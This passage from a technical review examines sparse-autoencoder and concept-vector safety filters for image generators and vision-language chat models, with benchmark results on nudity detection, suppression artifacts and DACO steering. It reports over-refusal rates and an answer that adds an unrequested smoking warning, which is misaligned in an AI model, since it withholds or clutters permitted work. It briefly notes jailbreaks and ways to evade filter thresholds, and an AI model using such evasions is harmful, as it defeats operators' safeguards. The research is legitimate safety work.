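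This mixed case helps separate two advantages that people claim for internal filters. The first is that outsiders can inspect them. Rando and colleagues could list what the filter looks for because it consists of 20 vectors that correspond to words, which would have been much harder with an ordinary trained network. Concept vectors provide this advantage wherever they are applied. The second advantage is catching unsafe content early, which requires reading the generator itself.

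### Reading features inside the generator

The prompt's embedding is available before denoising begins. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) put an SAE into Stable Diffusion's text encoder and use it to decide whether a prompt contains a target concept before they change anything. The classifier is "zero-shot" because they don't train a separate one for the target.

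Their test compares the embedding e with the SAE's reconstruction ê, rather than putting a threshold on the strength of a feature. The published rule gives a positive result if ‖e − ê‖² is below a threshold. The image generator receives the original embedding if the test finds no target concept, and an edited version otherwise.

Tian and colleagues chose 50 celebrities as targets. The reconstruction errors for these names were clearly separated from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and a large set of everyday captions. Images of the other celebrities and styles showed no measurable change, which suggests that the test rarely gave a false alarm on them. But the SAE's training data included the other celebrities' names, and names are unusually easy to recognise in a prompt. Few I2P prompts contain a telltale word, so a test that uses only the prompt's embedding may find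 little evidence of harm.

A filter that reads the denoising network can respond to the picture as it forms. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on activations from Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks and scored each feature i for each concept:

score(i) = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

Here μᵢ(with) is the feature's average strength on images that contain the concept, and μᵢ(without) is its average on images that don't. Dividing by the sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total, so a feature that is strong on every image doesn't get a high score.

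Cywiński and Deja checked the selected features by using them to tell apart the 20 kinds of object in UnlearnCanvas. Their classifier gives an image the most common label among the five images with the most similar feature strengths. It was highly accurate at most denoising steps, with an average of only 1.9 features per object. Stable Diffusion makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without. The researchers used activations from the second, so the result doesn't depend on reading the prompt.

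This shows that a few features can carry most of the information needed to recognise an object. It is weaker evidence about what each feature means, because the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing. Cywiński and Deja selected the features on the same images they used for the classifier, which may have inflated the result. The objects, such as dogs and butterflies, are also easier to define than harm.

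In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on unsafe content, using SANA-Sprint, a small diffusion transformer that can generate an image in one step. They generated nude and clothed versions of 40 scenes, used half of the scenes to choose a feature and kept the rest for testing. To make the test harder, they added 40 harmless images with swimwear, sports clothing, bare limbs or close-ups of faces. People labelled every image by what it showed, because the generator didn't always follow the prompt.

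The researchers picked the one of the SAE's 18,432 features that best separated the 77 labelled images in the first half. They scored each image by averaging the feature's 16 highest strengths among 1,024 locations. On 118 test images, 35 of them nude, the feature reached an AUROC of 0.980. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen nude image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of the 2,905 possible pairs, the feature put about 58 in the wrong order. Averaging over more or fewer locations hardly changed the result, even when all 1,024 were included.

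The test scenes were new and some of the harmless images were deliberately confusing, so this is good evidence that one feature can detect nudity. But the test covers only one concept in one small generator, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a controlled demonstration, not a validated moderation system.

Unsafe images can also be detected early without a concept dictionary. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) runs a small trained classifier on the noise that the U-Net predicts and stops generation if the classifier predicts an unsafe image. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses the U-Net's intermediate outputs from the first few steps. Those steps largely determine what the image will look like, and changing the prompt later leaves most of it the same. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes such methods with one general rule, in which a classifier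 f reads a signal Sₜ at step t and generation stops if f(Sₜ) = 1. The signal can be a feature's strength, the predicted noise, or an estimate of the finished latent.

The saving in computation therefore comes from reading the generator early, whatever the method. The saving shrinks as generators use fewer steps. In the nudity experiment, SANA-Sprint used a single step, so there were no later steps to skip.

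### How many flags are right

Even with an AUROC as high as 0.98, the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how rare harmful images are. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images and 1% of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful images and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

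Of the 293 flags, 95 are right, or about 32%. In general, if a share p of the images is harmful, the detector catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If harmful and harmless images were equally common, 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful images than real traffic does, so they make a detector look more precise than it will be in use. In Xu and colleagues' nudity test, for example, 30% of the images contained nudity.

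If 1% of images are harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of the flags to be right. A test with 83 harmless images can't establish a rate that low, because even if a threshold produced no false alarms on them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

An operator can still use an imprecise detector to select images for a second check. A large vision-language model, or a person, would then examine 293 images instead of 10,000. If the second check had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 harmful images and 4 harmless ones would remain flagged. In practice the two checks will probably confuse some of the same pictures, and someone may have altered an image deliberately to lower its score. A concept feature can help a human reviewer here, because a map of its strength shows which part of the picture caused the flag. (Some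 suppression methods use similar maps to choose which patches to replace.)

Even a filter that detects a concept perfectly will misclassify some images. A good nudity feature should activate strongly on both a photograph of a patient's chest in a dermatology textbook and Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, though neither is harmful. Raising the threshold until the painting passes would also let through pornography that shows no more skin. Xu and colleagues likewise note that nudity alone does not make an image harmful in every context.

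Suppose a museum runs the detector on 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are artistic nudes and none is pornographic. If the detector catches 95% of the nudes and wrongly reports nudity in 2% of the rest, it flags 1,130 pictures. Under the museum's policy, all of these flags are wrong, even though 950 of them correctly report nudity.

A filter could read a second feature, such as "clinical setting" or "oil painting", and require a higher nudity score to block an image when that feature is strong. Stable Diffusion's special-care rule does the opposite, lowering the thresholds in a sensitive context. But users could exploit the higher threshold by asking for pornography set in a clinic or painted in oils. The operator has to decide how much of this to accept, since the nudity score doesn't measure the purpose of the picture.

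### Features against simpler detectors

A dictionary feature can detect nudity and still be a poor choice if a simpler method detects it better. The obvious alternative is a dense linear probe, which uses the whole activation instead of a few dictionary features. As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare the two on the same activations for harmful images. Xu and colleagues report neither a linear probe nor an output classifier in their nudity experiment.

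The closest safety evidence comes from text. In research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat model, then tested them on different datasets with different jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Dense probes were almost perfect, even on the new data. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 features did fit it, but were distinctly worse than the dense probes on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

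A further test helps explain why. The researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It too did worse on new data than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had evidently discarded some of the information the task needed. The same could happen with images, especially for rare concepts such as gore.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that adding SAE probes to a choice of ordinary methods brought no average gain when training examples were few, classes were very unequal or labels were wrong. For each of 113 text-classification datasets, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved the final result. Under normal conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and the average result got slightly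 worse. A detector for harmful images will usually have few training examples and very unequal classes, and may also have wrong labels.

These are all language models, and images could be different. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, made the comparison for ordinary ImageNet classes. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of three image encoders and on SAE features of the same embeddings. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the raw embeddings and then with the SAE features:

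| Encoder | Ordinary photographs | Pencil sketches | Deliberately hard photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The SAE features helped slightly on ordinary photographs with two of the three encoders. Olson and colleagues think more tuning might have raised the scores for the raw embeddings. On artistic renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures, the features lowered the scores for all three encoders, with DINOv2 losing almost nine points. A safety filter has to handle this kind of change, since users ask for the same content as a photograph, a drawing or a marble statue.

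*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found a similar weakness in recognising AI-generated images. A sparse model built on named concepts was broadly competitive with a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, but its performance dropped substantially when the test images came from another dataset.

Dictionaries have a clearer advantage over probes when there are no labels, because probes can't be trained without them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses SAE features to detect unsafe text without labelled examples. The method's AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 0.94 on the language model LLaMA3-8B across a wide range of SAE settings, but it was only 0.64 to 0.76 on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. An operator would therefore still need some labelled data to find out whether the method works on a given model.

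Comparing concept scores with current output classifiers is harder, partly because many of these classifiers also use CLIP embeddings. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces its own image-safety model, lists among its competitors the Unsafe Diffusion classifier by Qu and colleagues, which sorts CLIP embeddings into sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, this classifier matched human labels more often than Stable Diffusion's original filter did. Both use CLIP, but the classifier is trained and the filter relies on fixed concept vectors, so this is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods on unsafe images. It doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the original filter has no concept for violence and the human labels covered unsafe content in general.

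Comparing detectors requires a shared test, because scores from separate papers can differ even for the same model and benchmark. *KidsNanny* (2026), which presents a moderation system for children, tested Google's ShieldGemma-2 on the sexual images in the UnsafeBench benchmark. It reported an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful images caught, of 76.7%. ShieldGemma-2's developers had reported 64.2%. The difference could come from the threshold, the wording of the instruction or the choice of test images. With a gap this large, we can't tell from the 0.980 in the nudity experiment whether an SAE feature is better or worse than ShieldGemma-2.

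There is therefore good evidence that feature strengths detect nudity, but very little that they detect violence or hate. There is no good evidence that they detect any of these better than a dense probe or a modern classifier. An operator with labelled images who only wants to flag harmful ones should start with a probe.

A dictionary can still help engineers find out what a detector relies on. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, such as ending in a bracket, and a probe could have learned that difference instead of harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar problems, so a dictionary may only be more convenient for this purpose. The stronger reason to find a feature is that it has a direction an engineer can try to subtract from the activations.

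## Suppressing a concept while an image is being generated

Suppression changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In the simplest version, the filter subtracts some amount of the concept direction d from an activation h:

h′ = h − a·d

The engineer has to choose where in the generator to do this and how large to make a. The two-vector example suggests subtracting exactly the concept's strength, which reduces it to zero. Most methods that researchers have tried on real generators subtract more than that, and the main objection to them is the effect of the excess on the picture.

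Suppression doesn't change the model, so an operator can turn it off for a user who needs nude images, such as a medical illustrator, or change the list of suppressed concepts between requests. However, every image takes some extra computation.

### Shifting the prompt's embedding

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, act on the text encoder, before denoising starts. They train an SAE with 3,072 features on activations from the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To suppress nudity, they write a concept prompt C, which is a list of words such as "naked", "topless" and "exposed", and run it through the text encoder to get its activations, x_C. The SAE's encoder, ENC, converts these into feature strengths and keeps the 32 highest for each token. The decoder then turns the strengths back into a vector, which the method adds to the embedding x of the user's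 prompt:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

A positive λ adds the concept and a negative λ suppresses it. The generator then runs as usual, with the steered embedding in place of the original.

On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 17.8% of the original model's images. The share fell to 0.36% with λ = −0.5 and to 2.59% with the weaker λ = −0.1. However, Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the SAE on the I2P prompts, so this test doesn't show how well the dictionary covers nudity in new prompts. But the method also did well on adversarial prompts from outside the training data, which suggests that the SAE had learned more than the I2P wording.

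Negative prompting, a much simpler technique that needs no SAE, came close to the SAE method in the same test. At each step, the sampler normally moves the image towards the noise prediction made with the user's prompt and away from the one made without it. Negative prompting adds words for unwanted content to the second prediction, so the image moves away from that content. This reduced nudity to 0.74% of images, or roughly 35 over 4,703 prompts, compared with 17 for the SAE method. The SAE's advantage was much larger on adversarial prompts.

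The added vector depends on the concept prompt but not on the user's prompt, so a request for a landscape gets the same shift as a request for pornography. In the two-vector example, subtracting half a unit of "nudity" from a clothed person, (1, 0), leaves (0.7, −0.4), although there was no nudity to remove. The filter nevertheless degraded harmless images only slightly. On captions of everyday photographs, FID worsened from 16.71 to 18.67, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. Kim and Ghadiyaram also showed 22 people pairs of harmless images made with and without the filter. The participants chose the filtered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%, and otherwise preferred neither.

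The same SAE also suppressed violence, with "violence, blood" as the concept prompt. Schramowski and colleagues' method suppressed slightly more at its strongest setting, but its FID was far worse, at 28.75. Steering the embedding added only 0.14 seconds to the 3.02 seconds that Stable Diffusion took per image.

An embedding has no locations, so the method can't restrict its changes to one part of the picture. Kim and Ghadiyaram noticed that strong steering sometimes altered other things, such as the style of a bench when they added winter to the scene.

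### Changing features at each denoising step

Cywiński and Deja's method, SAeUron, works inside the denoising network, where activations have spatial locations. To decide where to put the SAE, they disabled the network's cross-attention blocks one at a time and looked for the one whose removal most damaged the objects in the image. A different block mattered most for artistic style, so they trained a second SAE there.

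They select features with the same score they used for detection, but compute it separately for each denoising step because a feature's importance may change between steps. They keep only features in roughly the top 0.001% to 0.01%, which is one or a few of the dictionary's 20,480 features.

At each denoising step, SAeUron then does the following at every location in a 16-by-16 grid:

1. The SAE converts the activation into feature strengths.
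2. For each selected feature i, the filter compares the strength zᵢ with μᵢ, the feature's average at that step on a validation set. If zᵢ is no higher than μᵢ, the filter leaves it alone.
3. Otherwise it replaces zᵢ with γ · μᵢ(with) · zᵢ, where μᵢ(with) is the average on images containing the concept and γ is a negative number.
4. The SAE's decoder rebuilds the activation from the changed strengths. The filter adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct and passes the result to the next block.

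The comparison in step 2 makes SAeUron more selective than a fixed shift to the embedding, because SAeUron changes nothing where the concept's features are weak.

The negative multiplier, γ, is the contentious part. Suppose a "cat" feature has a strength of 2 at some location, its average on pictures of cats is 1.5, and γ is −30, the value Cywiński and Deja chose for cats. The new strength is −30 × 1.5 × 2 = −90. Setting the strength to zero would remove the feature's contribution at this block, but the prompt also enters through other cross-attention blocks, and features the filter did not select may carry part of the concept. A large negative strength probably works by outweighing these other contributions. Cywiński and Deja used −1 for every style but tuned γ separately for each object, ending with values from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for frogs.

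The SAE's training data also needs to include the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained SAeUron's SAE on half of the 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas, SAeUron removed those styles 99.8% of the time and the others only 51% of the time. A filter for gore would therefore need training activations from gory images.

Cywiński and Deja put SAeUron's extra generation time at about 10%, but later measurements vary. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, measured about 2% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 73% with SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that otherwise takes less than 0.7 seconds per image. A fixed delay is a larger percentage of such a short generation time, so operators should measure the overhead on the model they run.

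### Putting each concept in one feature

An ordinary SAE may split a concept across several features. The engineer then has to search for the right combination of features as well as the right multiplier, and changing several features is more likely to affect other concepts. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to gather each concept into a single feature.

They begin with ordinary SAE training. They then assign each concept the feature with the highest SAeUron score and continue training with an extra loss. For every concept c present in a training image, the loss contains the term

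−log σ(v_c)

where v_c is the encoder's score for the assigned feature before the Top-K cut, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term is close to zero when v_c is high and large when v_c is low, so training pushes the "cat" feature to activate whenever there is a cat. The labels come from the prompts behind the training images, which saves people from annotating pictures.

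A general sparsity penalty discourages a "cat" feature from also being active on pictures without cats, which this loss doesn't directly penalise. Another term penalises correlation between features from different groups, such as objects and styles. At generation time, SAEmnesia applies SAeUron's rule to the one assigned feature. Only the multiplier remains to tune, which cuts the search for settings by about 97%.

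### Good detectors that make poor controls

Several of the researchers behind SAEmnesia have since criticised this way of suppressing concepts, including in their own method. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) agree that SAE features detect and locate concepts well, but object that multiplying the features by negative numbers produces activations unlike any that the generator normally computes.

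The two-vector example shows how this can happen. A nude person has the activation (1.6, 0.8), which is one unit of "person" plus one unit of "nudity". Suppose that nudity's average strength on nude images is 1, so that the rule simply multiplies its strength by γ:

| Multiplier | Resulting activation | Length | Component along "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
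| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| −5 | (−2, −4) | 4.5 | −2 |
| −30 | (−17, −24) | 29.4 | −17 |

A multiplier of 0 gives exactly "person". At −5, the activation is more than twice its original length and points away from "person", because the two directions overlap. At −30, the original content contributes little to the activation. SAE training never produces negative strengths, so the decoder never learns to build sensible activations from them. The generator's later layers haven't been trained on such inputs either.

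Cassano and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations. With SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of individual values lay outside the unmodified model's distribution, and for SAEmnesia the figure was 28%. The lengths of the activations normally cluster around 100, but after steering some reached 1,000.

A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, checked the images for artifacts. It flagged an image if it contained a large blob that didn't match the surrounding style, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a ghostly silhouette on a plain background. Without any intervention, 2% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had artifacts. SAeUron raised the share to 57%, and SAEmnesia to 49.8%. People who judged a sample of the images also ranked the original model above SAEmnesia.

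Cywiński and Deja's procedure adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, but the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron leaves it out. If their experiments also left it out, some of the damage came from that omission. The omission can't explain all of the damage, because they also tested two methods that keep this part by subtracting a direction from the original activation, and these produced artifacts in 43.1% and 61% of images.

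Xiahou and colleagues found similar damage when they ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It removed four test concepts 97% of the time on average, but FID rose to 267. Their own method removed the concepts nearly as often with an FID of 82. On SDXL-Turbo, SAeUron did far less damage but removed the concepts only 44% of the time with one denoising step. Xiahou and colleagues were testing a competitor, and a different multiplier might have given a better balance between removal and image quality. Still, SAeUron did not combine reliable removal with clean pictures on any of the several generators tested in the two studies.

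### Replacing patches instead of steering

If the features locate a concept well, the filter can use them only for that and remove the concept another way. Cassano and colleagues call their version patch embedding replacement. At each denoising step, the filter marks every location where a selected feature is stronger than its average, along with the neighbouring locations, because traces of an object spread beyond its outline. It then replaces the activation at each marked location with one from a randomly chosen unmarked location in the same image, or with random noise if the whole image is marked.

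For a horse in a field, this means overwriting the horse with pieces of grass and sky. Each replacement is an activation the generator has just computed, so its values stay close to the normal range, and there is no multiplier to tune. Patch replacement with SAeUron's features removed the target object 85% of the time when the neighbours were also marked, but only 49% of the time when they were not. Copying from the nearest unmarked location removed fewer objects than copying from a random one, perhaps because nearby activations still contained traces of the object.

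The table shows the share of images with artifacts before and after the change. Cassano and colleagues adapted G-SAE, another supervised SAE, from language models.

| Method | Steering | Patch replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE for SDXL-Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% |

The SDXL-Turbo result is less impressive than it looks because patch replacement removed only 14% of the target objects, about the same as steering. Most of the clean images still contained what the filter was supposed to remove.

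Results improve with the other three SAEs, but artifacts remain far more common than in the original model (2%). In a separate comparison with SAEmnesia's steering, people preferred the patch-replaced image in 885 of 1,183 judgments and the steered one in 42. They rated both as bad in another 231 (almost a fifth).

The gains also depended on the object. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute this variation to how well the SAE detects each object. Patch replacement relies entirely on the locations the SAE marks, so if those are wrong, the filter overwrites harmless parts of the picture and leaves some of the target. The failure on humans matters for safety filtering because most of the content a safety filter has to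 remove depicts people.

### What happens to nudity

Cassano and colleagues also tested these methods on nudity, using the 4,703 I2P prompts and counting the exposed body parts NudeNet detected. The table separates the parts that most policies would treat as nudity from those that also appear in holiday photographs.

| Method | Breasts, buttocks and genitals | Armpits, bellies and feet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
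| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 381 | 743 |
| SAeUron | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| SAeUron's features, patch replacement | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia's feature, patch replacement | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 5 | 4 | 9 |

All these methods removed the great majority of the exposed parts, and patch replacement did about as well as steering with SAeUron's features. Adding a second feature to SAEmnesia cut the number of exposed parts from 47 to 9, so even supervised training had not confined the concept of nudity to one feature.

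A nudity detector can pass an image simply because it is too distorted to show any body parts. Cassano and colleagues checked the images from which one-feature SAEmnesia had removed nudity and found artifacts in 98% of them. Patch replacement lowered this to 39.7%. Much of the apparent success of steering may therefore come from damaging the image.

The main attraction of suppression over blocking is that it could give a usable picture to someone who never asked for nudity. I2P contains many such cases, since its prompts rarely sound toxic, and a filter that ruins nearly all of the resulting images does not help the people who wrote the prompts. If the filter ruins only pictures that would have been pornographic, an operator might not mind, since the user is no worse off than with Stable Diffusion's original filter, but suppression then has no advantage over that filter, which replaces such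 pictures with a black image.

The fourth premise of the case for internal filtering was that acting on a concept's direction removes the content and little else. For nudity, the evidence indicates that this does remove the content but also removes much else, at least when the action is a large negative multiplier. It also shows that a feature can respond to a concept, and even only to that concept, without being a good control for it. This is consistent with the weak relation that Kulkarni and colleagues found between interpretability and steerability in a chat model.

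Patch replacement keeps part of the premise. It uses the SAE to detect the concept and map where it appears in the image, but no longer uses the concept's direction to control generation. An SAE may not be the best tool for this, since simple linear probes have matched or beaten SAE features in most comparisons, and a probe applied at each location could also produce a map. Cassano and colleagues tested patch replacement only with SAEs.

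### Newer attempts to suppress without damage

SharedSAE, the method of Lei and Yao, keeps the original output of each block and subtracts a weighted sum of the selected feature directions. The amount subtracted depends on how strongly each feature is active at each location. For nudity, SharedSAE subtracts on average about five times the current strength of the highest-ranked feature, so it also pushes that feature well below zero. However, it caps the relative size of the change at 0.2 per denoising step.

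On a set of 142 I2P prompts, SharedSAE reduced the number of images with detected body parts from 59 to 1, and the one remaining detection was a foot. The best of five competing methods left 16. Lei and Yao compared the methods by these detections without also measuring an artifact rate, so a low count alone can't show that the cap solved the problem.

In their examples, the generator also sometimes replaced a suppressed horse or motorcycle with something else, such as a person, in the same position and shape. This happens because the rough layout of a picture forms early in denoising. One feature was among the ten strongest for cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove one animal can affect the others. When they removed a green truck, the green remained and spread into the background. These pictures may not look broken, so an artifact detector could miss the changes.

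Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, focuses on such shared features. During training, it makes feature strengths more alike for images with the same label and less alike for images with different labels. It gives most weight to the locations that attend to the concept's word in the prompt. As a result, the features it selected for the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects no longer overlapped. It was especially good at removing narrow combinations, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping other dogs and other cartoons.

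SAEParate still uses SAeUron's negative multipliers, and Kim and colleagues describe patch replacement as a solution to a separate problem. For many objects, including cats and dogs, they needed a multiplier of only −0.1. That suggests a gentler change, although the rule also multiplies by the feature's average strength, which may differ between SAEs. SAEParate's FID was 64, about the same as SAeUron's 62. FID here measures image quality for concepts the filter was meant to keep, so it doesn't show whether images look normal where a concept was suppressed.

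According to Lei and Yao, PEAK trains an SAE on the denoising network and finds features by contrasting prompts with and without the target concept. This improves the choice of features, but the objection is about how the filter then uses them.

*Concept Acupuncturist* uses suppression only to create training examples. Xiahou and colleagues run about 50 prompts for a concept, multiply the relevant features by a negative number, and record what one block of the network would then output. They train that block to produce these outputs itself and to keep its old outputs for other prompts. The generator then runs at its normal speed without an SAE. Strictly speaking, this is erasure, because it changes the weights.

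The training targets still come from negative multipliers (−8 for nudity), so the method could in principle teach the block to produce the same abnormal activations. On SDXL-Turbo with one denoising step, it nonetheless removed nudity 94% of the time, against 14% for SAeUron, though its FID was slightly worse (36 against 32). Training the block on ordinary prompts as well may limit the damage. But the method sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity, which Xiahou and colleagues attribute partly to how strong the suppression was and partly to the lack of a replacement target, such as "clothed".

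### Whether the results carry over to transformers

Nearly all of these measurements come from U-Nets, including those on SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, which are newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 but keep the same general design. SAeUron's figures for SDXL-Turbo show that results don't transfer reliably even between U-Nets.

Kim and Ghadiyaram applied their method to Flux, a transformer-based generator, and showed pictures in which nudity disappeared as they increased the steering strength. These examples show that steering the text embedding can work on Flux, but not how often it does. Several generators use the same text encoder, so they could share one SAE. Kim and colleagues adapted SAEParate to another transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo. SAEParate removed concepts more accurately than SAeUron did on the same model, but they call the test preliminary.

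All the nudity counts and artifact rates above come from U-Nets, so current transformers may not produce similar ones. To use methods that act during denoising, engineers would first need to find a suitable layer in the transformer. Detection is further along, because the SAE feature that recognised nudity so well in the work of Xu and colleagues came from a small diffusion transformer. That feature already has a strength at each location in the image, so an engineer could try patch replacement in that model without training a new detector.

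## Suppressing unsafe concepts in chat models that read images

In a chat model that reads images, the harm is in the answer. As the example of the bleach and the roommate's drink showed, the filter has to act on activations that already combine image and text. It also has to leave the model able to write a sensible reply, even if that reply is a refusal.

Luo and colleagues presented such a filter, Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control (DACO), at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. It uses the multimodal dictionary described earlier.

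### How DACO works

The concepts are the nouns in WordNet, 15,661 of them after Luo and colleagues removed duplicates. Examples come from CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. For each concept, CLIP measures how similar the name is to a caption (s_text) and to its image (s_image), and the method ranks the pairs by

distance = √(−(ln s_image + ln s_text))

A smaller distance means a better match. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the similarities. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 rather than 0.25. The formula therefore favours pairs in which both the caption and the image fit.

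For each concept, the 50 top-ranked pairs from a collection of more than 400,000 serve as examples, and 50 random pairs from the bottom quarter serve as non-examples. The lowest-ranked images were sometimes blurred or blank. The difference between the chat model's average activations on the two groups gives a direction for the concept in each of layers 15 to 19.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then gave each concept two scores from 0 to 1, one for how suitable it was to remove and one for how suitable it was to preserve. Next, the researchers trained an SAE for each layer, starting from the concept directions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model they tested, each SAE has 14,336 features.

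Training moves the directions, so a feature that started as "weapon" may end up representing something else. To label the trained features, Luo and colleagues average the directions of the top-ranked undesirable concepts and, separately, those of the top-ranked desirable concepts. They label a feature undesirable or desirable if its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the corresponding average is at most 0.11, and leave the other features unlabeled.

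While the model writes its answer, DACO changes each activation h to

h′ = h + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where aᵢ is −zᵢ for an undesirable feature with strength zᵢ, 0.7 for a desirable feature, and 0 for the rest. An undesirable feature thus goes to zero and no further, which avoids the large negative strengths that damaged so many generated pictures. The boost to desirable features is less selective. It is 0.7 whatever the input, so DACO adds the same vector for a question about soup as for one about explosives.

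DACO intervenes only on the first 50 tokens of the answer.

### Safety gains and their cost

The main tests use two sets of harmful requests with images. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 categories, and JailBreakV-28K covers 16 and includes jailbreaks such as role play. The classifier Qwen3Guard labels each answer safe (1 point), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (0). MMMU tests general ability with multiple-choice questions about images from 30 subjects, and MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look risky.

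These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV | MMMU accuracy | Over-refusal | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.652 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.09 | – |
| Safety prompt | 0.711 | 0.622 | 0.516 | 0.22 | – |
| Activation addition | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.441 | 0.18 | 10.8% |
| Sparse coding | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.12 | 49.4% |
| DACO | 0.984 | 0.841 | 0.521 | 0.11 | 14.6% |

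Activation addition adds fixed amounts of desirable directions and subtracts fixed amounts of undesirable ones, whether or not the concepts are present. It lowered the model's MMMU score by more than ten points. The version in this comparison used only ten directions of each kind, so a better selection might narrow the gap. Sparse coding uses the curated dictionary directly and removes only the undesirable concepts it finds, but solving for the concepts' strengths takes 0.077 seconds per token, compared with 0.0017 seconds for the SAE's encoder.

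Learning the dictionary contributed more than the choice of initialization. An SAE trained from an ordinary initialization scored 0.822 on JailBreakV, and initializing it with the concept directions raised the score by 0.019.

On MM-SafetyBench, DACO's lead over the next best method was much smaller with the other two models. With LLaVA-1.6, DACO scored 0.995 against 0.988 for activation addition, which again lost more MMMU accuracy. With InternVL3.5, DACO scored 0.987 against 0.983 for sparse coding. On JailBreakV, DACO beat sparse coding more clearly, scoring 0.803 against 0.690 with LLaVA and 0.970 against 0.926 with InternVL. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters.

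DACO lowered MMMU scores on every model in Luo and colleagues' results, from a loss of 1.5 points on LLaVA to 4.3 on InternVL, although they write in their appendix that it "matches the base model's performance" on that benchmark. Qwen's score on MM-Vet, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 68.1 to 65.0. These losses are modest relative to the gain in safety, but consistent.

The over-refusal rate doesn't measure some milder side effects. In one example, a user asks for an advertisement for a family beach holiday, and the image includes cigarettes. DACO's answer gives an unrequested warning about smoking before the advertisement, but it still counts as compliance. Another answer that the researchers present as a success contains the garbled phrase "I always don't think that is just a joke".

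For operators who can't spare the extra time, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on safe answers, using the SAE's directions to set the starting weights of the part they trained. This method scored 0.908 for safety on held-out prompts, compared with 0.872 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Who decides that a concept is undesirable

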